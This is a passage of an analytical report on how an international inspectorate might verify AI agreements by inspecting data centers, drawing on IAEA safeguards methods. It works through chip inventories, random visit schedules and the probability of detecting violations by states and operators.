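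Iran reasonably argues that no inspectorate could have worked normally at sites under attack, and the IAEA has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account. The European Union says the safeguards agreement remains in force and Iran cannot suspend it. Whoever is right about the law, the country's most important sites have had no chance of being selected for inspection for about seventeen months, and changing how inspection dates are drawn cannot fix that.

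Satellite images supply only part of the missing information. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no activity to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, but in February it had seen activity at some of them whose purpose it could not confirm. Containers of uranium hexafluoride are small enough for a State to move or store out of sight.

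Other governments can easily notice when a State refuses inspections, and they then know that something needs their attention. But refusal doesn't prove diversion, since a State may have other reasons to keep inspectors out. If inspectors return to Iran, they can't begin with a random sample, because they need an up-to-date list of items to draw it from. Iran would first have to declare what remains of the uranium and where it is. Inspectors would then have to compare that declaration with an estimate from June 2025, without camera or seal records for the time in between.

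## Proposals for inspecting AI data centers and how far the nuclear comparison holds

An AI inspectorate would start with even less information than inspectors returning to Iran. No international body collects declarations of AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train AI models on data and run them for customers. Companies keep these chips in data centers, buildings with the power, cooling and network cables that let thousands of chips work together.

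### What an inspector would check

The simplest task is to count the chips and confirm their type. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how this could work for chips under US export controls. The operator would send its inventory in advance, with serial numbers and a map of the racks. Inspectors would then read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with the list, much as IAEA inspectors do with fuel assemblies.

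Inspectors would also have to check that the chips are real. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that the equipment runs and to look for tampered labels. A stronger test uses the secret key inside each modern AI chip, which lets a working chip answer a coded challenge that a replica can't.

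An inspection shows where the chips are on one day. Two other methods could show it between visits:

- **Timing a reply.** A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, and an operator with unusually fast private links could make a chip look nearer than it is.
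- **Asking for the chip.** The inspectorate picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. This would disrupt operators very little. In one group of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center, technicians already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults.

It is much harder to find out what the chips have been doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the problem into four questions:

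- Did the operator really do the work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centers also do work that nobody declared?
- Does the State have data centers that it never declared?

A violator will look for the question the inspectorate answers worst. If the chance of detection is 80% for three questions and 20% for the fourth, a careful violator faces about a 20% risk of detection, however good the other checks are.

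### The legal and diplomatic position

As of early December 2026, no international regime inspects AI data centers. Krawec (2026) notes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that no international regulatory body for AI exists, and diplomacy since then has not produced one. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods for testing models and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

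Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that the two had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China promised more cooperation on AI, but that the two sides announced no major breakthrough. None of these commitments involves inspections.

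National rules go a little further. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, already uses on-site inspections, though Avellar and Grunewald describe it as underfunded and reliant on outdated technology. Foreign data centers that hold a special US authorisation must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The Chip Security Act, a bill that a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. These measures mainly concern where chips go and who gets them, so they would reveal little about what a company trains.

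### What the proposals say about choosing sites

In 2023 and 2024, much of the debate was about whether the world needed an "IAEA for AI." Critics often rejected the idea because of broad differences between AI and nuclear technology, such as how governments could enforce rules. Later authors have worked out the tools in more detail, but few discuss how an inspectorate would choose its visits.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, makes the most direct proposal for an inspectorate. It followed a research event at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026. They studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two States, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, inspectors from an institution carried out the inspections 47% of the time.

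They therefore propose creating a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty, modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, instead of giving the task to the IAEA. A monitoring network would track electricity use, chip exports and rented computing, and inspectors would mostly go where it detected something unusual. The treaty data show what governments have accepted, but not which arrangements caught violations.

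The number of sites inspectors would need to cover depends on what a developer can do with small ones. Baker and colleagues limit their framework to clusters with thousands of high-end chips, and say that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be more practical. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which developers will be able to split training between distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. Verification would then have to cover small sites as well.

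Some proposals do not require choosing sites at random. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which States would accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement between the United States and China in which both declare large training runs. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with inventories and ask for access when the evidence suggested a breach.

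| Proposal | Which sites | When inspectors would come |
|---|---|---|
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | "Top-tier facilities"; others after an anomaly or a State's request | Routine visits to the top tier, but no frequency, notice period or random draw |
| Baker and colleagues | Clusters with thousands of chips | Checks "at a chosen frequency"; random inspections for tampering with built-in security |
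| Avellar and Grunewald | Sites with export-controlled chips, chosen by risk and past compliance | Scheduled or unannounced |
| Daley | Sites where the evidence suggests a breach | On request |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Declared clusters | Continuous verification |
| Krawec | No rule in the main text | No rule in the main text |

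None of these gives a number of visits. Daley explains this with the test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not technical calculations. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the kind that needed the inspections.

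Governments would face a similar choice in an AI agreement. If the evidence of a violation lasts 90 days and visits come at a constant random rate, an average of three a year gives a 52% chance of at least one visit in that time, and seven gives 82%. Governments would have to decide what chance is high enough.

Choosing sites by anomaly alone would also leave data centers that looked normal and fell below the top tier with almost no chance of a visit. A State that knew the rules and wanted to cheat would do it there. The IAEA addresses this problem with additional random visits to ordinary sites, and routinely choosing a share of data center visits at random could do the same for AI.

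### Chips as items to count

Chips suit the IAEA's counting methods better than uranium powder does. They are separate items with serial numbers, so an accurate inventory has no measurement error. Suppose a site has 12,500 servers with eight chips each, and the operator has replaced 10% of the servers with replicas. Inspectors who test 22 servers at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one replica. If the operator has replaced only 1%, inspectors need to test about 230 servers for the same chance, which is still less than 2% of the servers.

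The chips are also easier to move than most nuclear material. Spent fuel needs a heavy cask, while a few workers can load a server into a van. An operator could borrow servers from another site to replace missing ones during an inspection, as a State might borrow fuel. Running many stolen chips together is harder to hide, because a large cluster needs a building and a lot of electricity. It would be easier to hide if training could be spread across many small sites, a possibility Harack and colleagues plan for.

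Unlike uranium, chips can serve a distant user without moving. A company in one country can rent computing power in another, so inspectors might account for every chip without learning who is using it. AsiaOne reported that the United States tightened its chip restrictions in November 2026, including for overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Remote rental undermines a basic assumption of the IAEA's planning, which starts with the facilities and technical abilities inside one State. An AI inspectorate would have to count the capacity that a State's companies can rent abroad, and would need the cooperation of every country that hosts it.

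The same chips can also do both harmless and dangerous work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast them with sarin, which has no civilian use, and point out that inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of whether a substance is present. Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem at enrichment plants, but they can measure the enrichment and compare it with a declared limit. No instrument can take a comparable measurement of an AI model.

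### The missing quantity and deadline

The IAEA uses the significant quantity to judge how much missing material matters. States have not agreed on an equivalent for computing. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as the work that thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months, and leave policymakers to set and update a more precise threshold.

Any such threshold would be hard to keep because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and chips become faster and more numerous. The amount of plutonium in a bomb doesn't shrink each year in the same way. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't prevent a given capability indefinitely. They see its purpose as overseeing the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

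A threshold also has to account for both the number of chips and how long they run. Suppose governments set it at the work of 5,000 chips over 90 days, or 450,000 chip-days. A data center with 100,000 similar chips could do that much work in four and a half days if it used all of them, or in 90 days if it used 5% of them and did declared work with the rest. Using every chip would be conspicuous even for a few days, but using 5% could fall within the margin of error of the inspectors' estimates.

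A State could also do part of the work in spare time at a declared site and the rest at a hidden one, keeping each part below the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on how long a State would need to turn nuclear material into weapon parts. For AI, the corresponding period might start when training begins and end either when training finishes or when someone could use the model to cause harm, and governments would have to decide which. An inspector who finds stolen plutonium before it becomes a weapon can still ask for its return, but an operator can copy a finished model and store it elsewhere. It would therefore be better to detect a forbidden training run before it finishes, which could mean within days at a large site.

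### Records that can disappear

Stolen fuel and undeclared enrichment can leave physical evidence for years, but chips look the same whether or not they trained a forbidden model last month. Most of the evidence is in records, such as logs of computing jobs, network traffic and electricity use, and the operator may control all of them.

If the operator deletes its logs immediately, the signature lasts only as long as the run. With twelve random visits a year, there is a 14% chance that an inspector is present during the four-and-a-half-day run. If the operator can't alter or delete the records, a single visit months later could expose it.

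Baker and colleagues describe several ways to obtain such records:

- The chips themselves could keep signed logs of their activity.
- Separate devices could copy the data that passes between chips.
- Power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used.

Inspectors might then visit mainly to check that nobody had tampered with these devices. Random dates would leave an operator no time to restore the equipment before inspectors arrived, as with the IAEA's visits to service cameras and seals.

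Most of this equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the hardware methods until research progresses substantially. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin much sooner, although these depend on staff telling the truth. Harack and colleagues judge that States can't verify rules on data-center computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

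Writing as a non-expert in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes from the delay that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centers to reopen. This is plausible, since it is far easier to confirm that a building is using almost no electricity than to establish what its chips are computing.

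### The sites and the States that own them

If an agreement covered only the largest clusters, an inspectorate would probably have far fewer sites than the at least 1,400 locations that the IAEA visited in 2025, and it might be able to visit every site each year. Random selection would then matter more for choosing visit dates and which servers to test than for choosing sites. Inspectors could also live nearby. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors spent thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, watching every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

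But if small data centers matter too, the inspectorate would again have to choose among many sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as ready to use now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Nuclear facilities and AI data centers both contain valuable secrets. A thief who copies a centrifuge design still has to build a plant, but one who copies a model's files can run the model on any suitable chips. Daley argues that gaining more assurance can reveal strategically valuable information, and that protecting this information leaves more uncertainty about compliance. Baker and colleagues suggest running tests inside secure hardware that releases only a result such as "pass" or "fail". This resembles the go/no-go measurement at enrichment plants, but it is much more complicated, and both sides would have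 to trust the computer that runs the test.

A yearly plan would also go out of date quickly. A company can build a data center in much less time than a nuclear plant usually takes, or fill an existing hall with new chips without changing the outside of the building. The IAEA can generally plan around facilities that will still be there in ten years, but an AI inspectorate would need reports of new sites and large chip deliveries throughout the year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect it would also have to keep rewriting its procedures, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

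The same authors doubt that an inspectorate could keep its staff. They estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate might need such engineers to judge whether a company described its training run honestly, though not to count servers.

The politics also differ, because random inspection has mostly developed in countries that had already given up nuclear weapons, while the United States and China are nuclear-weapon States used to voluntary offer agreements. The missile inspections show that nuclear-weapon States can accept much more inspection when the terms are reciprocal.

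Whether they would do so for AI depends partly on what they expect from the race. Daley points out that some arms control agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable. A government that thinks a lead in AI could give it a lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival.

### Why some specialists still use the comparison

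Krawec replies to the critics by comparing individual tools instead of whole organisations. The paper examines whether each of 24 of the IAEA's tools for evaluating States has a counterpart for AI. Some of them, such as analysing public information, don't depend on measuring radiation, so the physical differences between uranium and chips don't affect them.

The ratings for inspections are modest. The counterpart to the IAEA's inventory listing is a confidential report of all the hardware in a data center, including chips, servers and networking equipment. Krawec considers the report sound in principle but not very feasible in the short term, because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. Random inspections would face the same obstacle.

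Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to computing. They kept the agency's distinction between misuse of declared sites and activity at undeclared ones, which was the main lesson of Iraq. Avellar and Grunewald draw on the Iraq case to argue that export inspectors should do more than confirm what companies declare.

Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". On this view, people can learn from arms control how to think about access, secrecy and uncertainty, even if the AI race gives governments much less reason to restrain themselves. This seems the most defensible version of the comparison. The mathematics of random visits applies to any site where a violation stays visible for a known time, but the IAEA's numbers don't apply to data centers because they come from the properties of uranium and plutonium.

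One of the tools could be used before any treaty exists. Krawec suggests a public database of model releases, company disclosures, patents and computing hardware shipments, modelled on the IAEA's internal system for collecting open-source information. Independent researchers could build it without permission from a government or a company. Its coverage would be incomplete, but similar material has led to discoveries before, as in the Egyptian case of 2004.

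## A year of data-center inspections planned by the IAEA's methods

The proposals for inspecting data centers leave out the number of visits. A hypothetical example can show what a given number would achieve. Suppose governments have signed an AI agreement and an inspectorate holds a register of 200 declared data centers. The inspectorate sorts the sites only by installed computing power, into 10 very large, 40 medium and 150 small ones.

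Two hundred sites seems a reasonable number if the agreement covers mainly large data centers. In September 2026, *AI data centers*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. If the rest were in sites of the same average size, there would be about 195 sites worldwide. The remaining sites are probably smaller, because small sites are harder to find, so a register of all sites would be longer. The total is also rough because the database's share of computing power is uncertain. By 3 December, Epoch AI's *Methodology* put that share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

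Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first in November, with computing equipment that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a site that sets the record would have less than a third of the record computing power a year later. A fixed threshold for "very large" would soon take in dozens of sites, so the inspectorate would do better to define the class as the ten biggest sites and revise the list every year.

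### The plan

| Size class | Sites | Scheduled inventories | Random visits | Total visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10 | 10 | 30 (three per site) | 40 |
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 20 (half the sites) | 60 |
| Small | 150 | 0 | 30 (a fifth of the sites) | 30 |
| All | 200 | 50 | 80 | 130 |

If each visit took nearly five person-days including travel, the IAEA's average in 2023, the plan would need about 600 person-days a year. That is around 4% of the IAEA's own effort in the field, but it is a lot by the standards of arms control between rivals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites as a precedent the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which provided for 18 inspections a year.

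Each step copies something the IAEA does, but the IAEA's practices worked under conditions that data centers may not meet.

| Step | IAEA practice | What made it work | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of sites | States declare their nuclear material and facilities | A legal duty to declare, and ways to look for undeclared sites | No such duty yet |
| Inventory at 50 sites | Yearly physical inventory verification | Items that inspectors can count against the operator's list | Condition met for chips, but not for what they compute |
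| Three random dates at each very large site | Unannounced inspections at enrichment plants | Hiding the most serious violation takes longer than the notice | Depends on the violation |
| Draw of 20 medium sites | Random interim inspections at reactors | Seals and cameras cover the time between visits | Equivalent equipment mostly not ready |
| Draw of 30 small sites | 20% selection probability at German spent-fuel stores | Every store also has a yearly inventory | Condition not met, because small sites get no inventory |
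| Declarations of chip movements | Mailbox declarations at fabrication plants | Operators cannot withdraw an entry, and items stay long enough for a check | Probably achievable |
| Fewer visits for a good record | Integrated safeguards | A yearly conclusion that covers undeclared activity too | No equivalent conclusion |

The 20% for small sites comes from one of the few published figures. Avenhaus and Krieger report that the IAEA proposed a random inspection with a 20% selection probability for each of Germany's 16 spent-fuel stores. They calculated that four visits a year were enough. They also say that the joint IAEA-Euratom approach gave no justification for the 20%.

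Copying the 20% without the other checks would be a mistake. Under the German proposal, every store would also have had a yearly inventory, and Euratom planned an interim inspection of its own. The small data centers in this plan have only the 20% inspection rate, so most of them would go a whole year without an inspection.

Sorting by size is also crude, because it ignores who rents the chips and whether fast links join them to chips elsewhere. An inspectorate could in principle calculate the best schedule with game theory, but Avenhaus and Krieger counted 193,860 possible schedules for four visits to Germany's 16 stores, with at most two visits to a store, and considered a game of that size hardly feasible with standard techniques. With 80 random visits and 200 sites, there would be far more schedules, so simple rules are the only practical choice.

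### What the plan would catch

If a violation leaves lasting evidence, such as missing chips, and inspectors always recognise it, the chance of catching the violation equals the chance of visiting the site. The plan visits 30 of the 150 small sites, so it catches a violation at any one of them 20% of the time. If five small sites are in violation, the chance of visiting at least one is about 68%. If one small site stays in violation for five years and the inspectorate draws afresh from all 150 every year, the chance of visiting it at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

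At a very large site, an operator can time a violation to start just after the scheduled inventory, so inspectors could detect it only on the three random visits. If the inspectorate draws each date independently and the evidence lasts 30 days, the chance that at least one visit falls within that period is 1 − (335/365)³, or about 23%. If the evidence lasts 90 days, the chance is 1 − (275/365)³, or about 57%.

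The same method gives the chance for one site of each size:

| Site with the violation | Evidence lasts 30 days | Evidence lasts 90 days | Evidence lasts all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 23% | 57% | 100% |
| Medium | 4% | 12% | 100% |
| Small | 2% | 5% | 20% |

Half of the medium sites receive a random visit, but a 90-day violation at a medium site has only a 12% chance of being discovered. This is why Krieger and colleagues calculate the chance of detection separately from the chance of selection.

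A State that could do its forbidden work equally well anywhere would choose a small site. That would be possible if training works well when split across several sites, as Harack and colleagues assume in their worst case. If the work needed five small sites at once, each with evidence that lasts 90 days, inspectors would have a 22% chance of catching at least one, which is still much lower than their chance of catching the work at a very large site.

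If the inspectorate moved all 30 random visits from very large sites to small ones, the chance of catching a 90-day violation at a small site would rise only from 5% to 10%. At a very large site, the chance would fall from 57% to zero if the operator timed the violation to avoid the inventory.

The fixed quota of three visits causes a further problem because, as Avenhaus and Krieger note, an operator will know the number after the first year. The operator can then tell that no more visits will come between the third one and the inventory. If the inventory is at the end of the year, this period lasts at least 90 days in 43% of years.

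The inspectorate could avoid this by visiting each very large site at random times, at a constant average rate of three visits a year. The chances of detection would fall slightly, to 22% for 30 days and 52% for 90 days. The total for the ten sites would be between 25 and 35 visits in about two years out of three, and an inspectorate with 130 visits to make could probably absorb that variation.

The draw among small sites needs similar care because ownership of computing power is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. A company with a fifth of the small sites would see about six of the 30 visits, and a government could see every visit in its territory. Repeating the draw every quarter, with previously visited sites back in the pool, would help. Coverage would fall only slightly, since seven or eight visits a quarter would still give each small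 site just under a 19% chance of being visited during the year.

### Evidence that waits for the inspector

The plan is weakest at catching violations that leave only short-lived evidence, and retained logs would improve these results most. If every operator had to keep tamper-proof records of its computing jobs for a year, the chance of catching a 90-day violation at a small site would rise from 5% to 20%, because inspectors visiting on any later day would find the record. At medium and very large sites, the yearly inventory would be enough to catch the violation.

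If operators had to keep the records for five years, the five annual draws would give a 67% chance of catching even a single violation that ended long ago. Without the records, inspectors would have that chance only if the violation continued or left lasting evidence. Keeping records for one year would suit the larger sites, but small sites are visited every five years on average, so they would need to keep theirs longer.

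The IAEA gets a similar benefit from environmental samples and camera recordings, because the operator finds it hard to remove every trace from a building and cannot alter the IAEA's recordings unnoticed. A company can more easily doctor its own log files, which Wasil and colleagues list as an obvious way to evade data-center inspections. They also think inspections will probably need chips with built-in activity logs to detect unauthorised training. Many chips already in use lack them, and an operator with both old and new chips could run the forbidden work on the old ones.

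Inspectors may not have time to check every seal. Avenhaus and Krieger say that an inspector needs about five minutes to check one seal in a German spent-fuel store and has only two or three hours for this in a one-day visit. That allows about 30 seals. Suppose a very large data center has 1,000 sealed cabinets of servers. If the operator has opened one, checking 30 at random has a 3% chance of finding it. If the operator has opened 50, the chance of finding at least one is 79%. Electronic seals that inspectors can read from outside the hall would let them check all 1,000.

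The casks in a German store may stay closed for up to 40 years, but technicians have to open server cabinets for repairs. Avellar and Grunewald report a replacement rate of 0.45% a year for one group of chips. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, or eight or nine a week. If the cabinets were sealed, every repair would break a seal for an innocent reason. Seals would probably work better on equipment that technicians seldom touch, such as the network links between halls.

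Remote monitoring could make up for the shortage of visits at small sites. Suppose a monitoring device had a 50% chance of revealing a forbidden run, whether or not inspectors came. For a run with 30 days of evidence, the chance of detection would rise from 23% to 61% at a very large site and from 2% to 51% at a small one. At the small site, nearly all of the chance of detection would come from monitoring, and visits would serve mainly to check the device.

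The 50% figure is an assumption, and simple devices might not reach it. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements of electricity use may detect only large violations, so a meter could miss work that used a small share of the chips. The IAEA relies on equipment that the State has agreed to and that inspectors can check for tampering. In this plan, the inspectorate would have to install and maintain such equipment at 150 small sites, which would probably take more work than the 30 visits.

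### Declaring chip movements

An inventory shows what is on site on a single day. Suppose a company delivers 1,000 servers to a medium site in March and moves them to an undeclared building 60 days later. If it leaves them off its inventory list, the inspectors' count at the end of the year will match the list.

A random visit would probably not expose this. The site has a 50% chance of a random visit, and the visit has about a 16% chance of falling within the 60 days, so inspectors would see the servers about 8% of the time. Even then, they would have to record the serial numbers and notice at the inventory that the servers were gone.

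Now suppose that sellers and operators have to declare every shipment before it leaves, in a mailbox whose entries nobody can edit. The seller has declared 1,000 servers to this site, so at the inventory they must either be there or have been declared as shipped elsewhere. If the company names a destination, that site has to confirm the arrival. Staff could find the gap without visiting the site. The chance of detection would be high if the seller was honest, but the inspectorate would still need visits to check that declared servers existed.

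The IAEA uses this method at fuel fabrication plants, but data centers could meet the residence time more easily. Servers normally stay in a data center for years, so requiring them to remain for ten days after a departure notice would rarely delay a shipment. Broken servers sent out for repair would need an exception, which a violator might try to exploit.

Declarations could start before a treaty requires them. Krawec describes the IAEA's voluntary reporting scheme, through which States can send trade data as often as every month, even though their agreements do not require it. Voluntary reports would help build the register, but a State could leave out the shipments it wanted to hide.

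Regular declarations would also keep the register current. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) listed 75 sites in early August 2026 and 86 in mid-September. Part of that growth may come from researchers finding more existing sites, but an inspectorate would also have to keep up with a growing list. If it chose its small sites at random once in January and 30 new ones opened in February, the new ones would have no chance of selection until the next year. If it knew about them before the draw, all 180 small sites would each have a 17% chance.

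### Two hours' notice or a week's

The IAEA normally gives a power reactor a week's notice, while inspectors who arrive unannounced at an enrichment plant can enter the cascade halls within two hours. How much this difference would matter at a data center depends on how long the operator needs to hide a violation. The table is for a very large site where the evidence would last 90 days if the operator did not hide it. The times needed to hide the violation are assumptions.

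| What the operator has to undo | Time needed | Chance of detection with two hours' notice | Chance of detection with a week's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a forbidden job and delete its files | One hour | 0% | 0% |
| Return servers borrowed from another site | Two days | 57% | 0% |
| Remove undeclared racks and cables | Two weeks | 57% | 57% |

Short notice helps only with violations that an operator could hide if given ordinary notice but not in the shorter time. It can't catch an operator that needs only an hour to delete everything, which is another reason to want logs that the operator cannot delete.

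Avenhaus and Krieger report that at German spent-fuel stores the IAEA planned to give 24 hours' notice instead of arriving unannounced, but only where surveillance covered the time between the notice and the visit. Inspectors would review the recordings on arrival. A data center could have the same arrangement if cameras covered the loading docks and a trusted device recorded network traffic. The operator would have a day to arrange escorts, and the records would show any attempt to move servers or stop a job.

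Inspectors could hide their destination more easily in places with many data centers. Epoch AI lists 15 large sites in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia, so a team that landed in Texas would reveal little about which site it would inspect.

### Fewer visits for States with a good record

The IAEA makes fewer visits in States with the broader conclusion, and governments would probably ask for the same reward under an AI agreement. Suppose half of the 150 small sites are in States with a good record. The inspectorate could keep its 30 visits but make 10 in those States and 20 elsewhere. A site's yearly chance of selection would be 13% in a State with a good record and 27% elsewhere. Over five years, the chance of discovering a continuing violation at one small site would be 51% in a State with a good record and 79% elsewhere.

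The cut would have a greater effect at very large sites. Reducing random visits from three to one per site would lower the chance of catching a 90-day violation from 57% to 25%, and of catching a 30-day violation from 23% to 8%.

These reductions make sense only if a clean record is evidence of compliance. A State that kept a violation going at one small site, with evidence that never disappeared, would still have a clean record after five years about a third of the time. If the violation happened once a year and left evidence for 90 days each time, that share would rise to 78%. Five years without a finding would therefore be weak evidence that a State was not cheating at a small site.

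The IAEA had a firmer basis for cutting its visits because it had drawn the broader conclusion for the States concerned. A State without a reprocessing plant also could do little with stolen spent fuel. An AI inspectorate could not draw a comparable conclusion in its early years. Its mistakes would also matter sooner, because chips taken from a declared site work immediately in any building with power and cooling.

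### Changing one assumption at a time

The table's baseline is the original plan, which has a 20% chance of catching a lasting violation at one small site and a 57% chance of catching a 90-day violation at one very large site. Each row changes only one assumption.

| Change | One small site (20%) | One very large site (57%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence lasts 30 days | 2% | 23% |
| Inspectors recognise half the violations they visit | 10% | 29% |
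| The number of sites in the class doubles, but not the random visits | 10% | 34% |
| The random visits to the class double | 40% | 82% |
| Five sites are in violation | 68% | 99% |
| The operator can hide everything within the notice period | 0% | 0% |
| The site is not on the register | 0% | 0% |

Among the changes that require more visits, doubling the random visits looks the most attractive, but it takes 30 more visits in either class. Longer-lasting evidence achieves more. At a small site, the chance of detection is 2% if evidence lasts 30 days and 20% if it lasts a full year. To reach 20% with 30-day evidence, the inspectorate would need about twelve times as many visits, which is more than the number of small sites.

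The recognition rate depends on what the agreement forbids. Inspectors could recognise nearly all cases of missing chips, but recognising even half of forbidden training runs may be optimistic until trustworthy logs exist. An inspectorate could measure its own rate by hiding test violations at cooperative sites and sending inspectors who don't know about them.

A violator can mostly choose how many sites to use for violations. A careful State would use as few as it could, so the 68% is a poor guide to its risk.

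The last two rows matter most, because no number of visits can compensate for a long notice period or an incomplete register. The inspectorate can negotiate for two hours' notice or record what happens before inspectors arrive. The register is harder to fix. Epoch AI finds sites through satellite images, public permits and other open sources, and estimates that it can account for less than half of the world's AI computing power (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). Governments have more resources and could demand sales records from chip makers, so they would probably do better, but nobody has tested how much better.

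Suppose a State determined to cheat had a 50% chance of being able to use an undeclared site. Its risk of discovery by the planned visits would fall from 57% to 29% if it would otherwise cheat at a very large declared site, and from 20% to 10% if it would otherwise cheat at a small one. Doubling the random visits to very large sites would raise the 29% to only 41%.
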